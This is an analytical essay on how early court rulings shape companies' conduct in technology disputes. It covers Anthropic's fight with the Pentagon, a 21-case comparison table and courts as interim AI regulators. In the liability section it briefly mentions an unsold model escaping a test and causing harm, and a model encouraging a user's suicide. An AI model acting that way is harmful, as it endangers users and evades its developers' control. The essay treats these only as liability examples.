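After the conflicting decisions, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by an adversary. She refused to delay her permanent injunction for even seven days, because the government had obeyed an earlier injunction for five months without showing any harm.

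Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit disagreed with Judge Lin about retaliation. Its majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a danger to military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The decision did not overturn Judge Lin's ruling, because it concerned a different law and her court is in a different circuit. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Judge Lin had blocked the President's wider ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

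Contractors had to plan for both decisions. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, the technology trade group that helped fund Lerner and Rafert's cloud study, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors. Although these firms faced no damages claim for using Claude, they feared losing their largest customer, and a court order protecting Anthropic could do little about that.

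Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout, so neither the designations nor the rulings changed the conduct that started the dispute. It told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen. She attributed the rise to her injunction, but new users had surged before she ruled, which suggests that publicity also helped.

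On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

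## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eight days after Judge Lin's injunction, one federal agency restored Anthropic's products, while the Pentagon kept its ban. The table compares that ruling with 20 others. "Win" and "loss" refer to the side that made or used the new technology. The months run from the first ruling to the next court's decision, and a dash means there was no order to suspend.

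The last column shows how strong the evidence is that the ruling caused the conduct. Strong evidence leaves no serious rival explanation. Moderate evidence makes the ruling a likely cause among several, and weak evidence fits other causes equally well. These grades are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| First ruling | What it ordered | Stay | Months | Final outcome | Conduct before the final outcome | Evidence |
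|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Library of Medicine, 1972: loss | Nothing | — | 21 | Library won | Library kept copying; publisher offered licenses | Moderate, for the offers |
| Sony, 1979: win | Nothing | — | 24 | Sony won | Recorder sales kept growing | Weak |
| Kinko's, 1991: loss | Injunction and damages | No | No appeal | Settlement | Kinko's and other shops sought permission | Strong for Kinko's, moderate for others |
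| Texaco, 1992: loss | Nothing yet | — | 27 | Texaco lost and settled | No clear change | None |
| Bernstein (encryption), 1997: win | Narrow injunction against the government | Within 15 days | 20 | Government changed its rules | Companies kept obeying the old rules | None |
| Arriba (thumbnails), 1999: win | Nothing | — | 26 | Win stood | Google launched image search | Weak |
| Napster, 2000: loss | Broad injunction | After 2 days | 7 | Napster lost | Users rushed to download; Bertelsmann made a deal | Strong for the rush, moderate for the deal |
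| Grokster, 2003: win | Nothing | — | 16 | Grokster lost | Grokster added no filter | Weak |
| Google thumbnails, 2006: loss | Injunction for one publisher | After 38 days | 15 | Google won | Some removals, no redesign | Weak |
| Google in Belgium, 2006: loss | Removal, with daily fines | No | 56 | Google lost and settled | Google removed the newspapers | Strong |
| Cablevision, 2007: loss | Injunction | No | 16 | Cablevision won | Launch remained on hold | Moderate |
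| Wizzgo, 2008: loss | Injunctions, then damages | No | Closed first | Closure | Wizzgo and its rivals closed | Strong |
| Google Books settlement, 2011: rejection | Nothing | — | No appeal | Google later won on scanning | Google dropped its planned library | Strong |
| Aereo, 2012: win | Nothing | — | 9 | Aereo lost | Aereo raised $72 million and expanded | Moderate |
| Cox, 2019: loss | $1 billion in damages | — | 50 | Cox won | One rival settled its own case | Weak |
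| Ross, 2025: loss | Nothing yet | — | 19 | Appeals court agreed | Ross had already closed | None |
| OpenAI's chat records, 2025: loss | Preservation of deleted chats | No | No appeal | Duty ended after 136 days | OpenAI stopped deleting them | Strong |
| Character.AI, 2025: loss | Nothing | — | No appeal | Settlement pending | Company restricted minors and settled | Weak for the limits, moderate for the settlement |
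| Anthropic's books, 2025: mixed | Trial over pirated copies | Refused | Settled first | $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic settled | Strong, with the class certification |
| Perplexity, 2026: loss | Injunction | Before it took effect | 5 | Perplexity won the appeal | No change | None |
| Anthropic and the government, 2026: win | Injunction against the government | No | No decision yet | Still in dispute | One agency restored Claude; the Pentagon kept its ban | Strong for the agency |

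### Six explanations

An enforceable order is the best single predictor of a change in conduct. Six of the rulings came with an order that remained in force, and in every case someone under the order changed their conduct or, like Cablevision, held back. Judges suspended four other orders within 38 days. Of those, only Napster's had a clear effect, on users who expected a shutdown. Eleven rulings did not require anyone to change their conduct. Strong evidence links only two of them to a change, one to the end of Google's planned library and the other to Anthropic's settlement.

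Defendants' compliance with court orders is unsurprising, because judges can punish people who disobey. It is also little evidence of how rulings affect other companies. Kinko's rivals sought permission and Wizzgo's rivals closed, although no order covered them, while other search engines kept their thumbnails after Google lost. An appeals decision already supported the search engines, but the copy shops and French recording services had no such decision. A trial ruling probably influences outsiders more when no higher court has already ruled the other way.

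Damages counted per work had less effect than their size suggests. They may explain why Anthropic settled and copy shops were cautious, but makers of video recorders kept selling and Google kept scanning books despite enormous possible damages. In both disputes, stopping would not have erased liability for past conduct. The same was true for Anthropic, but unlike Meta, it also faced a certified class and an imminent trial. Large damages seem to push a company to settle once a court has fixed the number of works, but they rarely make it stop the disputed activity.

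Dependence on investors helps explain both Wizzgo's closure and Aereo's expansion after its win. However, the search engine Scour and the legal start-up Ross ran out of money before any judge ruled against them. The owner of Michigan Document Services, a small copy shop, openly defied the *Kinko's* ruling, while Google and OpenAI, which could easily afford to litigate, obeyed their orders promptly. A company's size may therefore be a better predictor of whether it survives until a ruling than of how it responds to one.

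A court's ability to stop a product seems to depend more on the company's control over it than on the number of users. Four of the cases fit the idea that products with few users are easier to stop. Cablevision's recorder had no paying customers when the company lost, Wizzgo had been open for three months, and Google's library did not yet exist, while the video recorder had millions of owners, which made a ban unrealistic. Napster and ChatGPT do not fit, because both had enormous audiences but each company controlled the servers and could change the service for everyone at once. Grokster's users could keep sharing files after the company closed.

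The effect of surprise is hard to test because researchers measured it in only one of these disputes. Shares in cloud companies barely moved after Cablevision's expected loss at trial but rose after its unexpected win on appeal. Lerner and Rafert say the win mattered outside the Second Circuit because it was the first decision in its area and came from a court with a reputation for favoring copyright owners. The 2006 ruling against Google's thumbnails is a likely counterexample. It probably surprised people because it departed from what the Ninth Circuit had said about a similar search engine, but Google changed little.

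The availability of a license seems to affect whether a company pays or closes more than whether it responds to a ruling at all. Courts issued injunctions against both Kinko's and Napster. Kinko's could buy permission for its course packs and stayed in business, while only one of the five major record companies made a deal with Napster. But the National Library of Medicine could have afforded the two cents a page for a license and refused to pay because it feared the precedent. Anthropic bought used books, which were cheaper than a license.

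The explanations overlap too much to separate with 21 cases. Wizzgo, for example, was under a court order, was small and had few users, so its closure supports three explanations.

### Wins and losses

It is not clear that companies expanded after winning as much as they retreated after losing. There is strong or moderate evidence that the ruling made the losing company give something up or hold back in five of the 13 losses, and that the winner expanded in two of the six wins. Those proportions are close, but the retreats were usually faster. Google removed the Belgian newspapers within weeks of losing, while Aereo took six months after winning to announce its expansion.

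Most winners were already selling their product when they won. Sony and Grokster had accepted the legal risk before the trial, so a favorable ruling let them continue what they were doing. An appeal was also pending or likely, which gave them a reason not to rely too heavily on the win. A losing company under a court order could not wait for the appeal. All five losing companies that made concessions were under an order that remained in force.

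Lerner and Rafert estimated how cloud companies' share of technology venture investment changed after each ruling. After Cablevision's win on appeal, the share rose by 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in the European Union. After Wizzgo's loss, it rose by 1.85 points less in France than in the EU countries used for comparison. The two effects look similar in size, but the French estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. France had no recorded cloud investment in the three years before the ruling, so the data could not have shown a decline.

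### Disputes and products missing from the table

Famous cases are not a random sample of disputes. The economic theory behind this problem comes from a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, which Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), review. In Priest and Klein's model, the two sides go to trial only if

plaintiff's estimate of its chance − defendant's estimate of that chance > (trial costs − settlement costs) ÷ damages.

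Suppose the damages are $10 million, a trial would cost the two sides $2 million in total, and a settlement would cost them $500,000. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than 15 percentage points. In a close case, a modest disagreement about the facts might lead the plaintiff to estimate its chance at 50% and the defendant to estimate it at 16%, so they go to trial. In a case that clearly favors the defendant, the same disagreement might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

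Courts therefore mostly decide close cases, and the first rulings in those cases are probably easier to reverse than the average ruling would be if every dispute went to trial. Klerman and Lee report that many studies support the central claim that litigated disputes are unrepresentative, but that there is only modest support for Priest and Klein's better-known prediction that plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials.

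The size of the distortion is less certain. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) examines New York records in which the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. This could mean that selection hardly matters, but the paper shows that the standard models could also produce this pattern. The distortion may be larger in disputes over new technology than in ordinary claims for money, because a company or an industry may refuse a cheap settlement to avoid a precedent, as the medical libraries did in 1972.

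Products that nobody built are even harder to study, because the products that reached the market don't show how many others did not. Cablevision's recorder and the SlingBox, a device for watching home television remotely, therefore cannot show how much *Napster* discouraged innovation, though Jotwell notes that some people would point to them as signs that the effect was small.

Interviews can partly fill the gap. Carrier (2013), defending the accuracy of his 31 interviews about *Napster*, said he had sent each person the quotations he planned to use. Twenty-eight replied and approved them, some with small corrections, and the law review checked the other three people's quotations against recordings. These checks make misquotation unlikely, but they do not show whether the interviewees remembered events correctly or predicted well.

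### How often courts reverse fair use rulings

Barton Beebe, a law professor at New York University, analyzed 579 federal fair use opinions from 435 cases between 1978 and 2019. Appeals courts reversed the trial court in 36 of their 115 majority opinions (31.3%). The rate was 33.8% through 2005 and 27.3% from 2006 on, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Beebe considers the overall reversal rate unexceptional for civil cases and warns that leading cases do not necessarily reflect everyday ones. In 2018, for instance, 18 of the 25 trial court opinions in his data concerned copied photographs. Reversals are more striking in the famous cases. *Litigating Fair Use* (Cendali, 2024) points to many in which a trial judge wrote a compelling opinion and an appeals court reached the opposite result with equal certainty. A later court reviewed 14 of the first rulings in the table, and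 seven of those disputes ended with the opposite result.

Official reversal rates for all federal appeals are much lower. *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (Stanzione, 2016) reported that 8.6% of appeals won a reversal in 2015. In the First Circuit, the rate was 14.4% in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts. These totals include criminal and prisoner appeals, while Beebe counted only published opinions that applied the four fair use factors, so the gap does not mean that fair use rulings are two or three times as likely to be reversed as other civil rulings.

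A more recent count, Authors Alliance's *A Comprehensive Review of Post-Warhol Appellate Decisions on the First Factor* (2026), found 12 appellate opinions since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which concerned an artist's use of a photograph. Seven found fair use and five rejected it, including one opinion that the court later vacated. The review does not count reversals, but at least one of the five opinions rejecting fair use reversed a trial court. In *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), the appeals court reversed a trial judge who had found fair use on her own initiative after the defendant failed to respond to the lawsuit (Debevoise, *Copyright's Big Year*, 2026).

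A company deciding whether to follow a new ruling could start from Beebe's reversal rate of roughly three in ten, but that rate covers only cases that were appealed and did not settle first. It leaves out *Kinko's* and Anthropic's partial win on AI training, so it does not show how often unreviewed rulings are wrong.

### A stronger research design

Ideally, researchers would compare similar disputes in which chance decided who won. Galasso and Schankerman came close to this in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), which studied the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases nationwide. A computer program randomly assigns three judges to each case, within limits such as availability, and the majority decides. The rate at which individual judges voted to invalidate patents ranged from 24.4% to 76.2%.

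For each case, Galasso and Schankerman used the judges' votes in other cases to calculate the chance that the panel would invalidate the patent. If three judges vote for invalidity 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, and their votes are independent, the chance that at least two will do so is 35%. For judges with rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, it is 65%. Because panels are drawn at random, this difference is unrelated to the technology. Owners defend promising technologies harder, and other inventors build on those technologies more, so a simple comparison of valid and invalid patents would mix the effect of invalidation with the effect of the technology's promise.

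Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 decisions between 1983 and 2008, and the court invalidated at least part of the patent in 39% of them. They measured later innovation by counting how often other owners' new patents cited the disputed one over the next five years. Inventors must cite relevant earlier patents, even those a court has invalidated.

Invalidation increased these citations by about 50% on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that new inventors were entering the field and not just reacting to publicity. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The whole effect came from more small firms building on patents owned by large firms. Galasso and Schankerman infer that licensing tends to break down between large owners and small newcomers. Investors in cloud start-ups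 told Lerner and Rafert about a similar problem.

Patent owners who lost reacted differently. Galasso and Schankerman's *Patent Rights, Innovation, and Firm Exit* found that invalidation reduced an owner's own patenting by 50% on average over five years, with a large effect on small and medium-sized firms. This supports the idea that smaller companies react more strongly to a loss. It also shows that one decision can encourage some companies and discourage others, so a study that follows only one side could misjudge the total effect.

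These estimates do not directly apply to first rulings by trial courts. When the Federal Circuit invalidates a patent, everyone in the country can normally use the invention. A trial judge's ruling on a product binds only the parties, and other companies must still guess what an appeals court will do. An effect that took more than two years to appear would also usually come after the next decision, because the typical wait in the table was about 20 months and ten of the 14 waits lasted two years or less.

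Assigning judges to panels at random also does not make the cases representative. Of the 1.8 million patents granted between 1980 and 1999, 0.45% led to litigation, and only 0.05% reached a Federal Circuit decision on validity. Galasso and Schankerman expect invalidation to encourage more follow-on innovation for these patents than for patents in general.

Researchers could try the same approach with trial judges, since many federal courts assign cases at random. But plaintiffs often choose which court to sue in, and there are few suitable cases. Beebe found 433 trial court opinions on fair use in 42 years, or about ten a year nationwide. Most judges would have too few to reliably estimate how they tend to rule, and a new technology may produce only one or two first rulings before companies have to decide what to do.

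## Trial courts as temporary rule-makers for AI: the case for and against

Around the start of October 2026, at a lawyers' discussion about regulating AI, the new chief judge of the Northern District of California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out the rules, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*. The Northern District is the federal trial court that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

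Several writers think courts already act as temporary rule-makers for AI. Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, examined 500 court and agency decisions from 39 countries and jurisdictions and concluded that "courts are already regulating AI." Jamison and Chelle call American courts a third force in AI governance, alongside European legislation and the American preference for markets. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongly cause, largely governs the most powerful models until legislatures do more. These writers are describing what courts do, and they don't all approve. Ramakrishnan thinks the United States urgently needs regulation as well.

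### Rules already in force

Legislatures have passed more AI laws than these accounts can suggest. Jamison and Chelle wrote in May 2026 that states had enacted only a few AI bills, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts almost 150 enacted in 2025 alone, from more than 1,200 introduced. Most states have avoided broad rules for AI developers, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for the most powerful models.

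| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination by employers that use AI | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 189 | Automated decisions about consumers | Takes effect January 1, 2027, but enforcement is on hold |
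| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policies and, for the largest models, risk assessment | In force since August 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Compensation for injuries from defective products, including software | Covers products put on sale after December 9, 2026 |

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that the EU never adopted a companion law on AI liability.

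Congress has passed no general AI law, though the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate deepfakes. Federal agencies also use older laws, for example to sue companies that make false claims about their AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but Levy (2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*) found that they increasingly do. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) sees an appetite for strict regulation in the Congress elected in November 2026, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

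A lawsuit paused enforcement of Colorado's AI Act before any judge had ruled on the act. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal government joined on its side. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act, or any law that replaced it, until the trial judge ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), xAI need not make that request until the attorney general has written the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law on May 14. The lawsuit may not have caused the replacement, since the governor had his own doubts about state regulation.

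### Why rely on courts?

A judge must rule on a lawsuit brought by a grieving parent or an unpaid author even if Congress has not legislated on AI. The judge can decide the case on its facts without predicting how the technology will develop. Jamison and Chelle consider this an advantage over detailed statutes, which can quickly become outdated.

Lawsuits also bring out facts. The exchange of evidence in *Bartz* revealed how Anthropic had obtained its books, and music publishers then used that information in their own case. No American regulator had required the company to disclose it.

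The prospect of paying damages can make companies more careful. Ramakrishnan argues that the best general rule for developers is negligence, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. This rule can cover a model's many uses, and it applies even when an unsold model escapes from a test and causes harm. After the *Garcia* ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) advised companies to test chatbots for dangerous output and keep the results, as manufacturers do. It also warned suppliers, because the judge had let claims proceed against Google for providing computing services to Character.AI. The article gives a lawyer's advice but doesn't show whether companies followed it.

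But liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers. Internal documents hurt both Napster and Grokster in court, and an AI developer may reasonably fear that a study of its model's risks will do the same. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because much of the expertise needed to understand those risks is inside the companies.

Ramakrishnan also identifies a problem with very large harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to lose a $60 billion judgment. Its shareholders will be left with nothing unless it earns more than $10 billion first. A reckless product launch with a 20% chance of earning $20 billion now looks attractive to them, however much harm it might do, because they already expect to lose their entire investment. Legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate risks or hire independent evaluators, but Ramakrishnan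 doubts this would be enough. In 2024, he had argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better choice, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge.

### Years in court, months between models

The first trial ruling on AI training, *Ross*, came in February 2025, and the appeals court affirmed it in September 2026. Between the two rulings, OpenAI launched its programming agent Codex and Anthropic released Claude 4, six days apart in May 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a newer model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. That month, Stanford's AI Index reported that models had gone from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on a major coding test in one year.

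Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, compares the progress of a lawsuit with the growth of a company. In the first three months of 2026, the court's list of filings in *The New York Times* v. OpenAI grew from number 1,082 to 1,266, and the two sides were still arguing over evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the same period.

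A case can remain relevant after a new model is released. Whether a developer may copy a novel for training, for example, is much the same question for Claude 4 as for its successors. Speed matters more when a case depends on how a product works, as with Perplexity's shopping assistant, because the company may redesign the product before the judges rule. Courts can move quickly when someone asks for an injunction. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic within a month of the Pentagon's formal designation, and the Ninth Circuit took less than five months to overturn the order against Perplexity.

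Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, worries more that while a case is pending, companies will invest, customers will come to depend on the product, and judges will become reluctant to rule against an industry that has grown so large. The AI rulings so far are consistent with this but do not prove it. Judge Chhabria wrote that most unlicensed training is probably illegal, but he ruled for Meta. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, which had closed years earlier. Neither decision threatened a generative model that people were using. However, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Sony in 1981, when millions of Americans already owned video recorders, so a large market does not always deter judges.

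Delay can also slow adoption. Wilf-Townsend suggests that health care companies may avoid AI tools until they know who is liable for mistakes.

### Evidence, money and guesswork

Judges rule on the evidence and arguments the parties present, which is largely why Meta won *Kadrey*. Outsiders can file briefs, and later plaintiffs can bring better evidence, though those plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers once worked for the leading AI companies and still depend on them for access to models. He would let a jury decide without expert testimony when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide.

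R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that only the largest companies can afford years of lawsuits and settlements. Ross and Scour support this point, since both closed before any ruling. Regulation has fixed costs too, and a ten-person company may find a safety audit as hard to afford as a lawyer. But legislators can exempt small companies, as California did by reserving SB 53's heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while plaintiffs have no obligation to spare them. Insurance might help smaller developers, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) considers how its availability should affect the amount of liability that courts impose.

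R Street also complains that confidential settlements hide useful information. Some settlements are public, including Anthropic's with the authors and one by iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected older applicants. Jamison and Chelle think the iTutorGroup settlement made clear that employers remain responsible for their software. But a settlement gives weaker guidance than a precedent, because a defendant with a good defense may still settle to avoid legal costs or a huge class action.

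Conflicting rulings leave companies unsure what the law allows. A developer reading the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* opinions in June 2025 could not tell whether competition from a model's output would count against its fair use defense. Supporters of judge-made law can reply that disagreement is useful because an appeals court can compare two fully argued positions and choose the better one. But that requires an appeal, and Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* prevented one on the training question. Jamison and Chelle note that AI cases are concentrated in California and New York, so fewer courts are trying different approaches than the number of courts in the country suggests.

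Texas Policy Research's *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats* warns that companies adapt to court standards before legislators act, so legislators find the policy already set. Congress can usually still change the rule, as it did for library photocopying in 1976. But a late change may disrupt contracts and products that companies based on the earlier rulings.

### Harms that no plaintiff can bring to court

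*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) analyzed 559 federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute and compared their subjects with those in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures.

| Subject | Share of court opinions | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.8% | 0.2%, in the closest category |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 4.7% | 14.9% |
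| Safety failures and limitations | No clear counterpart | 26.4% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | No clear counterpart | 8.5% |

The comparison is rough because the database has no category for copyright, its reports are not a random sample of harms, and the search for opinions missed those that used terms such as "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence." Even so, Yu and Hutson reasonably conclude that existing law shapes the cases more than the distribution of harm does. Copyright owners have a clear claim and can seek statutory damages. Someone rejected by a hiring system may not know why, may have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, or may have signed a contract that requires private arbitration.

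Officials can bring some cases that individuals cannot. For example, only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither approach deals well with near misses, such as a model almost helping someone make a biological weapon, because nobody has an injury to sue over. This is the best argument for rules that apply before harm occurs. Several scholars cited in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) prefer such rules to lawsuits afterwards.

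### *Trump v. CASA* and narrow orders

Trial judges will keep ruling first on many AI questions, and a mistaken ruling can do damage before an appeals court corrects it. The simplest way to limit that damage is to write a narrow order. The 2006 injunction against Google, for instance, left most of its image search alone. Narrow orders benefit defendants and their users, but other copyright owners have to bring their own suits.

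The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) now requires some of this restraint in orders against the government. Three trial judges had barred officials from applying President Trump's order on birthright citizenship to anyone in the country. The justices held, six to three, that such *universal injunctions* probably exceed the power that Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief, even if that incidentally helps other people. For example, an order protecting one pregnant plaintiff's child gives her complete relief, and extending it to every other family would not add to that relief.

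The Supreme Court suspended the injunctions against the citizenship order only where they went further than the plaintiffs needed, without deciding whether the order was lawful. It left the lower courts to decide how much protection the states in the case required, and it left class actions available. Thirteen days later, a New Hampshire judge certified a nationwide class, according to the online guide *Trump v CASA*.

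*CASA* changes little in disputes between private companies, where injunctions already bound only the parties and those acting with them. But when a company challenges a government's AI policy, the ruling favors the government and hurts small companies that might once have relied on a larger rival's injunction. The government can still agree to broader protection than a judge could order. Chambers describes Colorado's agreement with xAI as putting the whole AI Act on hold, which probably protects more companies than a court order for xAI alone would have.

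### Stays, bonds and faster appeals

A stay helps the party that would otherwise have to obey the order, such as Perplexity, and harms the party that has to wait for relief, such as the record companies suing Napster. A partial stay, like the one in *CASA*, can reduce that harm by suspending only the part of an order that looks mistaken.

Injunction bonds also protect defendants, but only if judges set them high enough. The bond in Napster's case would have covered little of the company's loss. A bond equal to a company's full value would protect it better, but most individual authors couldn't afford one and so couldn't get an injunction. Judges therefore need to consider what the plaintiff can pay.

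Faster appeals help everyone waiting for an answer, including companies outside the case, but are less welcome to a party that needs time to gather evidence. The current rules make an injunction easier to appeal than a ruling on liability alone, so a judge who cautiously decides liability first may delay the correction of a mistake. Judge Bibas avoided this delay in *Ross* by certifying an early appeal. Wilf-Townsend urges judges to give more weight to speed when they decide how much further evidence a case needs. He also suggests that legislators write clear *safe harbors*, conditions under which a company knows it will not be liable.

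### Payment and lower damages

A judge can let a product stay on the market and make the company pay for using the plaintiff's work. The Supreme Court encouraged this flexibility in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which held that a patent owner who wins does not automatically get an injunction. This approach favors the product's users and companies with cash, but a start-up may be unable to afford the payments. Owners receive money but lose the right to refuse use of their work, an objection the Ninth Circuit raised in *Napster*.

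During an appeal, a defendant can make payments into an account that neither side controls. In *Amado v. Microsoft*, a patent case, the trial judge suspended an injunction on condition that Microsoft set aside $2 for each copy it sold. He later awarded the inventor 12 cents a copy, and the appeals court told him to reconsider the amount. If the defendant wins its appeal, the court can return the money, but a company that closes under an injunction may never reopen. AI training would be harder to price, because one model may use millions of works by owners who are not in the lawsuit.

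Courts can also reduce damages when the law was unsettled. The appeals court in *Michigan Document Services* threw out the finding of willfulness for this reason. Copyright law already requires courts to waive statutory damages for libraries and nonprofit schools if their staff had reasonable grounds to believe that their copying was fair use.

Congress could extend that waiver to companies that copied before any appeals court had ruled. A developer that trained on 100,000 registered works would then no longer face a minimum award of $75 million. This would help small developers most, since they are least able to survive such an award. Authors would lose much of their bargaining power, because the provable loss on one book may be no more than the price of a copy. To avoid rewarding piracy, Congress could limit the waiver to works the company had obtained lawfully.
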